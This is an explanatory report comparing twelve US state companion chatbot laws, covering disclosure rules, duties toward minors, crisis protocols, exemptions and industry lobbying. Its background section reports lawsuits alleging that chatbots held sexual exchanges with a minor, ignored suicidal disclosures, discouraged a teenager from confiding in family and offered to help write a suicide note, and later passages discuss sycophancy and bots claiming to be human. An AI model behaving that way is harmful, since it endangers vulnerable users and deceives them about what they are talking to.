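# What twelve US state companion bot laws require of AI providers

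## What did the September 2026 analysis say, and which laws does it cover?

A companion bot is a chatbot that responds in a human-like way and sustains a relationship with its user over many conversations. It stores details from earlier sessions, adapts its manner to the user and often asks about the user's feelings unprompted. People use them as friends or romantic partners, and sometimes in place of a therapist. Companies such as Character.AI and Replika build products for this purpose, but a general assistant like OpenAI's ChatGPT can also serve as a companion if a user regularly returns to talk about their life.

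Between May 2025 and July 2026, twelve US states enacted laws on companion bots. The laws place duties on the provider, the company that makes the chatbot available to the public, which most of the statutes call the "operator". On 1 September 2026, three lawyers at DLA Piper published a comparison of all twelve laws. They found four shared principles: providers must tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, and keep the bot from posing as a licensed professional.

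### Why the states acted

Lawsuits over the deaths of three teenagers shaped the public debate. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI bot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and her complaint describes romantic and sexual exchanges between the boy and the bot. Juliana Peralta of Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she died in November 2023. Her family's suit, filed in September 2025, alleges that she told a Character.AI bot about her suicidal thoughts and that the app neither pointed her to help nor ended the conversation.

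Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents' complaint, filed that August, alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If OpenAI is right, a duty to refer users to a hotline would have changed little in his case. The statutory definition of a companion bot also matters here, because a law limited to products sold as companions would not cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant.

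Garcia testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, as did Raine's father, Matthew. The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release on the state's law, *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), cites parents' testimony to Congress that companion bots had failed to refer their children to crisis resources. The bill's Senate sponsor, Lori Urso, said chatbots had encouraged distressed people to harm themselves or had not properly discouraged them.

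Companion bots had by then become common among teenagers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. These figures don't show how often the bots cause harm, but they explain why legislators treated three deaths as a warning about a widely used product.

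The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) opens with findings that give the reasons for the law. They list bots that simulate emotion in ways that may confuse minors, design features meant to lengthen sessions, and minors who rely on bots in crises the bots aren't fit to handle. The findings also link chatbots to social media. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had put children at risk and deceived the public about the safety of its platforms, and it set civil penalties of $375 million. Hawaii's legislators cited the verdict as proof that states can hold companies accountable for addictive design. They also warned against making companies collect identity documents to check ages, an issue on which the states disagree.

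Support came from both parties. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills followed by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that tracks privacy and AI legislation, and Republicans introduced 46%, according to its report *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Nebraska's bill, which its sponsor introduced at the governor's request, passed its final vote 49 to 0, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026). Idaho's bill passed 21 to 12 in the Senate and 54 to 12 in the House, according to the roll calls in the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026). Arizona's legislature passed a similar bill, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in June 2026.

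### The lawyers and their four principles

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws for companies that have to comply with them. It appeared in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy. All three writers work at DLA Piper, a law firm that advises such companies. Danny Tobey chairs its AI and data analytics practice in the Americas, Ashley Carr is a partner, and Michael Atleson is of counsel, a senior position outside the partnership. The article draws on alerts the firm had already sent to clients. Because it takes the companies' perspective, it is more useful on what a provider must build than on whether the duties protect anyone.

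According to the September 2026 analysis, disclosure is the principle common to all twelve laws. A provider must tell users, clearly and conspicuously, that they are communicating with an AI system. Some states require a notice at the start of a conversation, others require it to be repeated during the conversation, and several set a stricter schedule for minors. For adults, the requirement is sometimes conditional. In Hawaii, for instance, a provider must notify an adult only if a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human.

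Ten of the twelve laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add duties toward minors. Tobey and colleagues sort these duties into four groups: blocking sexually explicit content, avoiding techniques that prolong use (such as points and rewards), preventing emotional manipulation and dependency, and giving parents tools to manage privacy settings and screen time. Most of the laws require "reasonable measures", and most of these duties apply once the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to assess users' ages themselves by commercially reasonable methods, though Georgia requires this only before a user reaches features that may generate sexually explicit content.

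All twelve laws also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for recognizing talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. In many of the states, a provider may not offer the bot without one. Some laws make providers publish the protocol on their website, and several extend it to violence against others, eating disorders or severe emotional crises. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further step when a user keeps showing signs of danger.

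A less common rule, which the lawyers attribute to "several" of the twelve laws, bars providers from programming or permitting a bot to claim that it is a mental health professional or can provide licensed care. Colorado's law also covers other occupations, including dietitians and attorneys. At least eight states have separate statutes on mental health bots, including Rhode Island, which enacted a law on AI in therapy together with its companion bot law.

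The lawyers' reading of Connecticut's law does not match the statute. They describe a ban on offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The companion bot sections of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) contain no such test. They let a provider serve minors if its measures to prevent the listed harms "meet or exceed industry standards". The difference is large for a provider, which can show what measures it took even though almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of a bad answer.

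The Act differs from the analysis's description in three other ways. It covers only bots able to sustain a relationship, but the analysis groups it with the laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover chatbots that simulate human conversation more generally. Its duty to stop a bot from claiming to be human protects users of every age, which the lawyers say is true only of Washington's law. Its crisis protocol requires both evidence-based detection and referrals in line with clinical best practices, but the lawyers name only Oregon and Hawaii as referring to clinical standards. The lawyers may have worked from an earlier version of the bill, but a provider that relied on their analysis for Connecticut would plan for the wrong requirements.

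The analysis also does not cover who can enforce these laws, what penalties they carry or whether they can survive a constitutional challenge. By contrast, in April, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) put private rights of action first in its list of trends. These rights let a person sue a provider without waiting for the state. Tobey and colleagues mention that attorneys general and private plaintiffs keep bringing cases over harm from chatbots, but they do not connect those cases to the twelve statutes.

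### The twelve laws and their dates

Three of the laws are in force as of early December 2026. Five more begin to apply on 1 January 2027 and the last four on 1 July 2027.

| State | Bill | Signed | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C | 9 May 2025 | 5 November 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
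| Colorado | HB 26-1263 | 29 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | 27 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | 31 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | By 23 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | HB 2225 | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | 11 May 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Idaho | S 1297 | 31 March 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | 3 May 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
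| Nebraska | LB 525 | 14 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

Published guides disagree about several of these dates, usually because a bill has more than one. In the clearest example, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives Connecticut's date as 1 October 2026. The Act's sections on AI subscriptions, whistleblowers at the largest AI developers and software that helps make employment decisions took effect then. However, the companion bot provisions, sections 4, 5 and 6, take effect on 1 January 2027, so Tobey and colleagues have the year right. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) describes the same staggered timetable, with provisions starting between October 2026 and January 2028.

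Colorado's law also has two dates. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation database, lists the act as effective on 12 August 2026, the day it formally became part of state law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) starts the provider's duties on 1 January 2027, which is the date a company has to plan for.

Iowa presents a similar problem. Biometric Update's *Iowa law puts labeling, AI reminder requirements on conversational chatbots* reports that the law took effect on 1 July 2026 but that the state will not enforce it for a year. However, the enrolled text of the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417* states that the Act "applies July 1, 2027", so the duties themselves, not just the penalties, wait until then. The Office of the Governor of Iowa's *Governor Kim Reynolds signed the following bills into law* (2026) announced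 the signing on 3 May.

Trackers cite Nebraska's chatbot law under two different bill numbers because legislators folded the chatbot bill, LB 1185, into LB 525. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) opens with an Agricultural Data Privacy Act on who owns the data from a farmer's tractors and fields, and the chatbot provisions come after it.

Individual duties can also start later than the rest of a law. Hawaii's providers must report to the state annually on crisis referrals starting on 1 January 2028, eighteen months after the rest of the law took effect. California's reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027. All the requirements in the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) take effect together on 1 July 2027.

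### Why other counts differ

In August, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed sixteen enacted chatbot laws in fifteen states, including all twelve in the table. The other four come from Maine, New Hampshire, Utah and New York, and at least the first three are not companion bot laws.

Maine's statute requires disclosure when a consumer could mistake a chatbot for a person in a commercial transaction, whether or not the bot offers companionship. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), New Hampshire's law makes a provider liable for endangering a child if its chatbot knowingly facilitates or encourages harmful conduct such as self-harm or substance use. Utah's law covers mental health chatbots. The remaining law, New York's S 9008C, passed as part of the state budget for fiscal year 2027. Tobey and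 colleagues count states, so a second law in New York could not have raised their total.

Another discrepancy comes from timing. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), written in June by a firm that follows state legislation, reported that twelve states had enacted companion bot laws in 2026. It named only eleven, two of which (New York and California) had acted in 2025, and described Hawaii's bill as still awaiting the governor's signature. MultiState's total was one too high when it appeared, but Hawaii's governor signed the bill in July, and the eleven states plus Hawaii are the same twelve that the DLA Piper lawyers use.

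Trackers also differ on whether to count laws that never mention chatbots. Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in mental health care, and their rules can apply to a chatbot that offers therapy. The Future of Privacy Forum leaves both laws out of its count because neither defines a chatbot. A company that treated any of these lists as complete would miss duties under consumer protection or health care statutes.

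### Changes since 1 September 2026

Colorado has made the clearest change since the analysis appeared. The state's attorney general had then only proposed rules on how to judge a provider's safeguards, with comments due by 26 October. The state adopted final rules on 19 November, six weeks before the law's duties begin.

New York's legislature passed two further chatbot bills in 2026. S 9408 covers toys that contain a chatbot. S 9051 is broader and was sponsored by Senator Gonzalez, who also sponsored the state's 2025 companion bot law. The governor had signed neither as of August. As of 19 November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) still listed a New York bill as pending. New York bills often reach the governor as late as December, so an unsigned bill can still become law.

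California's main pending proposal was a pair of matching bills on companion chatbots and children's safety. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that SB 1119 passed the Senate on 19 May and AB 2023 passed the Assembly a week later. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, had two other bills moving: SB 867, on chatbots in toys, and SB 300. The legislature's session closed on 31 August, and the governor had until the end of September to sign or veto what it had passed. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum no longer listed California's bills as pending, which means that each had either become law or failed. Providers that built their California compliance around SB 243 need to check which bills became law, because any new law could add to SB 243's duties toward minors.

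The number of chatbot bills kept growing, from 98 in 34 states in the August tracker to about 126 in 37 states by November. One of them, Michigan's SB 760, had passed one chamber and would allow both private lawsuits and enforcement by the attorney general. In Congress, the House had passed the KIDS Act by August, and Senate committees had approved two other chatbot bills.

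## Which chatbots do the laws cover, and who shaped the exemptions?

A chatbot's provider must comply with these laws even if another company built the underlying language model. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an article for the privacy association IAPP, describes which chatbots are covered as the most consequential difference among the states. If a product falls outside a state's definition, its provider has no duties under that state's companion bot law, even if some users treat the product as a friend. Most definitions combine a general description with a list of exemptions, and technology companies lobbied over both.

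### Three kinds of definition

California's SB 243 defines covered chatbots by what they can do. It covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human-like traits and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* rightly calls this definition broad, since marketing a bot for homework doesn't exempt it if it can also act as a confidant. Washington's definition also covers bots that sustain a relationship with the user.

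According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, California has enacted further requirements for companion chatbots available to children since it passed SB 243. More therefore depends now on how the state defines "companion chatbot".

New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, is narrower. It covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship only if the system remembers earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. Because all three are required, a provider could exempt a product from the law just by stopping it from asking those questions.

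Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska describe the chatbots they cover most broadly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of its act, the law covers an AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. The bot doesn't have to remember anyone or act like a friend. The word "primarily" is the main limit in the description itself, since a company could argue that its product mainly writes code or finds documents and that conversation is only how users control it.

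The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which the state's attorney general proposed in August 2026, defined which services count as public. The draft included free and paid services, with or without a sign-up page, but excluded tools that a company gives only to its own staff behind a login. It also treated selling or licensing a chatbot service to a third party as making it publicly available, so a developer that licenses a finished chatbot could owe duties alongside the company that runs it.

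Connecticut's law belongs with California's, although the DLA Piper lawyers put it in the broad group. Eichen and Leong leave it out of that group. If a Connecticut company with a simple question-and-answer bot followed the DLA Piper analysis, it would prepare for duties it doesn't have.

### What the exemptions leave out

Almost every state exempts business tools, but some exemptions are narrower than others. California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, a company's own operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance, so a bot with any other use loses the exemption. New York has a similar exemption for bots that a business uses solely for customer service, and a looser one for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Under the second exemption, the provider's marketing helps determine whether a product is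 exempt, and some personal use by customers does not necessarily bring it under the law.

Colorado's exemption also depends on a product's main purpose, covering services that a company designs and markets mainly for commercial use by other businesses. Rule 8 of the August draft listed three factors for the Department of Law to consider, among other circumstances: whether any consumer can reach the interface, whether the company markets the product mainly to businesses, and whether specific business functions dictate the design. All three would favor exempting a meeting assistant sold to law firms, but the first would count against exempting a chatbot that has a free public version as well as a business plan. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the department's revised draft of 6 October still did not cover workforce tools behind a login.

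California and Colorado exempt some video game characters. California's exemption applies only if the character's replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game. Colorado's law exempts a character whose dialogue focuses on the game and doesn't continue on unrelated topics. Under the August draft, the department would also consider whether the chatbot is the main or only component of the game, so an app that consisted of a flirtatious character and a points counter would probably not qualify by calling itself a dating game.

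California also exempts voice assistants, but only in stand-alone devices such as smart speakers. The assistant must not sustain a relationship across conversations or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. The exemption covers a speaker that sets timers and plays music, but probably not a newer one with a chatbot that remembers its owner's troubles. An assistant in a phone app would not qualify because it is not in a stand-alone device.

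Colorado's exemption for chatbots on a "narrow and discrete topic" matters most to ordinary companies. Under the August draft, the department would look for a bounded task, such as checking on an order, answering a billing question or booking an appointment. Bots that work through menus, buttons or fixed rules could qualify if they were unable to generate sexual content or converse about suicide or self-harm. The draft is less clear about support bots built on large language models, which can complete the same tasks but can also respond to almost anything a customer types.

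The most disputed clause is the embedded-feature exemption, which covers some chatbots built into another application or website. Colorado's version comes from the state General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which a Senate committee adopted on 5 May 2026. It conditionally exempts features within another program, but not features of social media platforms or anything designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction.

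The exemption also doesn't apply to anything that is itself a "conversational artificial intelligence service", the term the statute is defining. If this limit refers to the embedded chatbot, the exemption helps only chatbots that were never covered, so it has no effect. If it refers to the program around the chatbot, a chatbot inside a shopping site is exempt because the site is not itself a chatbot. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives a clause some effect, which favors the second one. The August draft doesn't settle the point, though it applies the companionship test to the chatbot, not the program around it.

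According to Tobey and colleagues, Hawaii is the only state of the twelve without exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions. But *Six states, one playbook*, an investigation by Transformer, a publication that covers AI, found that the March 2026 version of Hawaii's bill exempted chatbots housed within another service. If the lawyers are right about the enacted law, legislators removed that exemption between March and the governor's signature in July. The lawyers were wrong about Connecticut, so a provider has good reason to check Hawaii's final definition before relying on their account.

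The practical difference may also be smaller than it sounds. The lawyers don't count Hawaii among the states with the broadest definitions, and a bot that only tracks parcels doesn't need an exemption from a law about bots that sustain relationships. The missing exemptions would matter more for borderline products, such as a talkative game character or a shopping bot with a personality and a memory.

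### Colorado's test for emotional companionship

Two of Colorado's exemptions, including the one for embedded features, exclude chatbots "designed to simulate emotional companionship." Stand-alone public chatbots fit the law's general description whether or not they offer companionship, so this phrase doesn't determine whether the law covers them.

Under Rule 8 of the August draft, the Department of Law would weigh all the circumstances, including three named factors. One is human-like design, such as personalized dialogue or the option to give the chatbot a name, gender, avatar or invented past. Another is the ability to recall the user's traits, preferences and earlier conversations. The third is whether the company's training and release of the product "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address" sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them), or output that simulates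 empathy and offers constant validation.

These factors apply to much more than companion apps. Memory and personalized dialogue are common in general assistants, and sycophancy is a known fault of language models that a company may not want. Under the draft, failing to address it could still count as evidence of design. This makes some sense as a way to judge a product, since a teenager who becomes attached to a flattering chatbot faces the same risk whether or not the company intended the flattery. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "designed", and a company that lost its exemption this way could reasonably argue that the rule went further than the statute.

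The draft had a separate list for the phrase "designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction". The department would look for features that raise the emotional intensity from one session to the next, favor emotionally immersive responses or draw users back for reassurance. It would then look for safeguards that encourage users to turn to people in their lives and remind them that the bot isn't human. It would also check whether the company has tested that those prompts work, whether they still work after a model update, and whether the company promptly fixed the weaknesses that tests or real incidents revealed.

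An exemption in Colorado may not be permanent. For example, a travel site might add a booking assistant that qualifies as an embedded feature, then switch a year later to a model that retains information about customers and chats warmly with them about their personal lives. The site might then have to comply with the Chatbot Safety Act, even though it hasn't launched a new product. A company that relies on the exemption would need to repeat its assessment whenever the model changes and keep the test results.

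A company needs to check each factor against the rules the department adopted in November, which become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### Five chatbots under three laws

The table applies the definitions of California, Colorado and New York to five familiar products. No court has settled the uncertain entries, and the Colorado column uses the August draft where the statute leaves a question open.

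| Chatbot | California | Colorado | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered if it asks unprompted emotional questions |
| General assistant such as ChatGPT | Probably covered | Covered | Uncertain |
| Chatbot inside a search engine | Depends on whether it can sustain a relationship | Probably exempt | Probably outside the law |
| Game character | Exempt if it can discuss only the game | Exempt if its dialogue stays on the game | Covered only if it meets all three conditions |
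| Shop's support bot | Exempt if used only for customer service | Probably exempt | Exempt if used solely for customer service |

A companion app such as Replika is the easy case, since it normally does everything that New York's definition lists.

The California and Colorado laws both appear to cover ChatGPT, but for different reasons. California's law looks at whether a chatbot can respond in a human-like way and return to a subject over many conversations, and ChatGPT can do both. The law exempts tools "used only for" productivity, but this is little help to OpenAI because people also use ChatGPT for other things. Colorado's law looks at whether a service is open to the public and whether its users talk to it in ordinary language, which is true of ChatGPT. It would not cover a version that an employer provides only to its staff.

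OpenAI has better arguments in New York. It could say that ChatGPT answers questions and doesn't simulate a relationship, or that the company designs and markets it mainly for research and efficiency. Much would then depend on whether ChatGPT asks the kind of unprompted emotional question that the statute describes. Ending an answer about exam revision by asking whether the user felt lonely might qualify. If ChatGPT never asked such questions, it would not meet one of the law's three conditions for coverage. New York's law could then exclude the kind of product at issue in Adam Raine's case.

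Colorado's law probably exempts a search engine's chatbot because it is a feature of a larger website. The exemption does not cover a stand-alone app, even one that runs on the same model. Google could therefore have to provide the law's protections to a Colorado teenager in its Gemini app but not in the chatbot on its search page. That could change if Google gave the search chatbot a persona and a long memory, since both count toward companionship under the draft rule. California's law has no general exemption for embedded features, so whether it covers the search chatbot depends on whether the chatbot can meet a user's social needs.

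Game characters are more likely to be covered if they can hold open-ended conversations. A game blacksmith who talks only about swords is exempt in California and Colorado. California's exemption depends on what the character can discuss, so a blacksmith who can also discuss a player's depression loses it even if no player ever raises the subject. New York has no separate exemption for games. Its law applies only if a character remembers the player, asks about the player's feelings unprompted and sustains a personal dialogue, but a character in a romance game could easily do all three.

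Commentators are divided over the shop's support bot. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026) puts a mortgage servicer's virtual assistant and a lender's support bot "squarely inside the definition" in Colorado. Both fit the general description because they talk to the public in a human-like way. However, a company has a good case that a bot answering billing questions falls under the narrow-topic exemption, and if the bot is on the company's website, it can also argue that the bot is an embedded feature. Letting the bot chat freely would weaken both arguments. IAPP's *A view from DC* similarly warns that companies that use chatbots to build brand loyalty may easily stray into regulated territory.

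### Who shaped the text

In California, the lobbying began with the general definition in Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected in April 2025, while the bill was still in committee, that it would burden general-purpose AI models. Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for the state, told a committee that his members agreed with the bill's intent but that its definitions were far too broad, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*. The concern was that the bill would cover tools like Google's Gemini.

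Opponents made the same argument against AB 1064, a stricter California bill on children's use of companion bots. Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon. He wrote in an op-ed that nearly any AI tool would fit the bill's definition and that the bill could discourage companies from making educational tools for children. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills* reported that a new coalition of AI startups repeated the point in advertisements. Industry groups that had opposed SB 243 came to support it after winning concessions. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

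The companies had reason to worry about SB 243's definition, which still depends on what a chatbot can do and so probably covers general assistants. TechNet's prediction about Gemini was therefore a fair reading of the text. This breadth may not be a defect, since the Raine family's lawsuit concerns a general assistant.

By early 2026, advocates and industry were both offering legislators proposed text. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published a model law in January. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) describes its approach as a workable framework that does not outlaw chatbots, and it lists state organizations including Georgia Watch, Oregon Consumer Justice and Texas Appleseed. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* described advocates and industry as competing to shape the rules.

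In an investigation published in March, Transformer found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska were structurally similar to the one Oregon's legislature had passed that month, but with changes that favored companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited lawsuits by users and contained careful wording on when a provider must treat someone as a minor. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March.

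Critics told Transformer that the exemptions would protect large products while letting legislators claim success. Sam Hiner, executive director of the Young People's Alliance, said the bills would leave minors without protection, "cementing the status quo." Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of supplying entire bills and then using other groups to make it look as if the bills had local support. Transformer noted that the exemption could spare Google and Meta, which both put chatbots inside services people already use.

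Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's part in them. Koustubh Bagchi, a vice president at the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, did reply. He said he had not seen any model bill and described Google as consistent in what it asked of legislators on each provision. His group objected to Hawaii's bill because it feared the bill would push companies to check users' ages or collect too much data about them.

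This evidence shows that Google lobbied for some of these bills and sought changes to at least one, but not that it drafted them. Transformer inferred coordination from the shared wording, which is reasonable, since legislators in five states are unlikely to have thought of the same exemption independently. But shared wording can also spread when one legislature copies another. Oregon's finished law can't have been the model for every bill, because Colorado's sponsors introduced theirs on 19 February, before Oregon's had passed. An earlier Oregon draft or a common source elsewhere would fit those dates better.

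Five of the six bills became law, including Nebraska's, which Transformer had expected to die in committee. Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth. Colorado's bill changed considerably before it passed. A source told Transformer in March that amendments to remove the exemptions might be under consideration. In May, the Senate committee's text limited the exemption for embedded features but loosened the one listed just before it by striking the words "narrowly tailored".

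For Colorado, the critics were right about only some products. Meta's assistant inside Instagram or Facebook doesn't qualify for the embedded-feature exemption, because the clause excludes features of social media platforms. A chatbot on Google's search page probably qualifies. In a state that adopted the exemption without Colorado's conditions, both companies would have a much stronger case that the law doesn't cover their embedded chatbots.

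The bills that Google supported could also cover some products that Oregon's law does not, so the comparison favors Oregon less than critics implied. According to the DLA Piper lawyers, Oregon's law covers only bots that sustain relationships, while the laws in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska start with nearly every public chatbot and then exempt some. A stand-alone assistant with no memory and no persona could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not Oregon's.

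Business and advocacy groups continued to disagree over Colorado's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed some of the October revisions but objected that several provisions still went beyond the statutes. The comments covered both the chatbot law and a separate Colorado law on automated decisions. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department for stronger rules under both laws, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

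## When must a chatbot say that it is not human?

All twelve laws require providers to tell at least some users that they are talking to an AI, but the required frequency varies widely. The strictest states require hourly reminders for teenagers, while an adult in California may never see a notice. Some laws also restrict what the bot may say about itself, since a notice is of little use if the bot then claims to be a person.

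### Who gets a notice, and when

In California, Hawaii and Oregon, whether a provider must notify adults depends on how human the bot seems. Under Oregon's law, as summarized in Oregon State Legislature's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026), a provider must give notice if a reasonable person using the bot would believe that they were interacting with a natural person. Because the test is what a reasonable person would believe, it doesn't matter whether a particular user was fooled.

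This test may do little for users of the products legislators had most in mind. A company that advertises an "AI girlfriend" and labels every character as artificial can argue that it owes adults no notice because no reasonable adult would mistake the bot for a human. The provider of a general assistant with a plain interface could make the same argument.

The bill that Washington's legislature first considered required a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. The law it passed requires one in every case, at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) likewise contrasts Washington's law with California's, which uses the reasonable-person test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls Washington's law the most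 prescriptive of the three West Coast laws and California's the most limited.

The laws often require more disclosure to minors. Washington requires reminders every hour instead of every three hours if the provider knows that the user is a minor or directs the bot at minors. California requires reminders only for users the provider knows are minors. Every three hours, the provider must tell them that the bot is not human and that they should take a break (Knobbe Martens, *State Spotlight*). California providers must also disclose that companion bots may not be suitable for some minors.

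The intervals in the table come from MultiState's June summary, which leaves out Hawaii, with corrections where a statute, an official document or a law firm's account gives more detail. MultiState is the only source for the intervals in Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York and Rhode Island.

| State | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| California | Notice only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours, if the provider knows the user is a minor |
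| Colorado (August draft rules) | Daily at first use, then every three hours or a permanent label; also when the user asks | Permanent label on a screen; repeated audio notice on a voice product |
| Connecticut | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Georgia | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Hawaii | Notice only if a reasonable person could be misled | Not in MultiState's list |
| Idaho | No interval listed | Every three hours |
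| Iowa | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Nebraska | No interval listed | Every three hours |
| New York | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Oregon | Notice only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours |
| Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Washington | At the start, then every three hours | At the start, then every hour |

MultiState's summary matches the Washington bill and the law firms' accounts of California's law. Colorado's draft rules describe a permanent on-screen label for minors and let a provider use the same label for adults instead of periodic reminders. The summary leaves this out and lists Colorado only as a state with reminders every three hours for everyone.

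MultiState's map has a category for states that require hourly reminders only for minors, but its written list puts no state in that category. Before programming a reminder timer, a provider should therefore read the statutes of the seven states for which this report relies on MultiState's summary.

### One evening under different laws

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a companion app at 6:00 p.m. and chats without a break until 10:30, and the provider knows the user's age. In Washington, the app must show a notice at 6:00 and reminders at 7:00, 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00. Connecticut also requires hourly reminders, so the user would see four. In California, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island, the only required reminder comes at 9:00. Under Colorado's August draft, a label would stay on the screen throughout the chat.

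If the provider didn't know that the user was 15, the teenager in Washington would get the adult schedule, with one reminder at 9:00, unless the provider had directed the bot at minors. In California, the teenager would not get the 9:00 reminder and might see no notice at all if the app was obviously artificial. The effort a provider must make to look for signs of a user's age therefore matters as much as the interval between reminders.

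Breaks can also affect whether a reminder is due. If the teenager stops at 8:15 for a shower and returns at 8:30, a provider could treat the evening as two conversations, each under three hours. The teenager would see a notice at the start of each but no three-hourly reminder. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's version of the law, uses "continued interaction" for users generally and "continuous interaction" for minors but defines neither phrase.

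Colorado's draft did address this by defining a continuous interaction as a series of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity", even across separate conversations or chatbot characters. A user who switched characters would therefore not start a new interaction. The draft gave no length for a temporary pause, though, so a provider would still have to decide whether two hours away from the app counted as one.

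Many people also use these products in sessions too short to trigger a timed reminder. Someone who talks to a bot for twenty minutes every night for a year may grow very attached to it without ever seeing a reminder that appears after one or three hours. That user would see only an opening notice or a permanent label.

### When the bot says it is human

Washington's law also requires a provider to take reasonable measures to stop its bot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing anything else that contradicts the notice. This duty applies to users of every age.

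A stricter earlier draft, Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, would have required providers to "prohibit and prevent" such claims, with no reference to reasonable measures. A language model can produce a false answer despite its maker's precautions, so a provider could have broken the law with a single bad reply. Under the softer wording, the provider can defend itself by showing what it did to prevent the reply.

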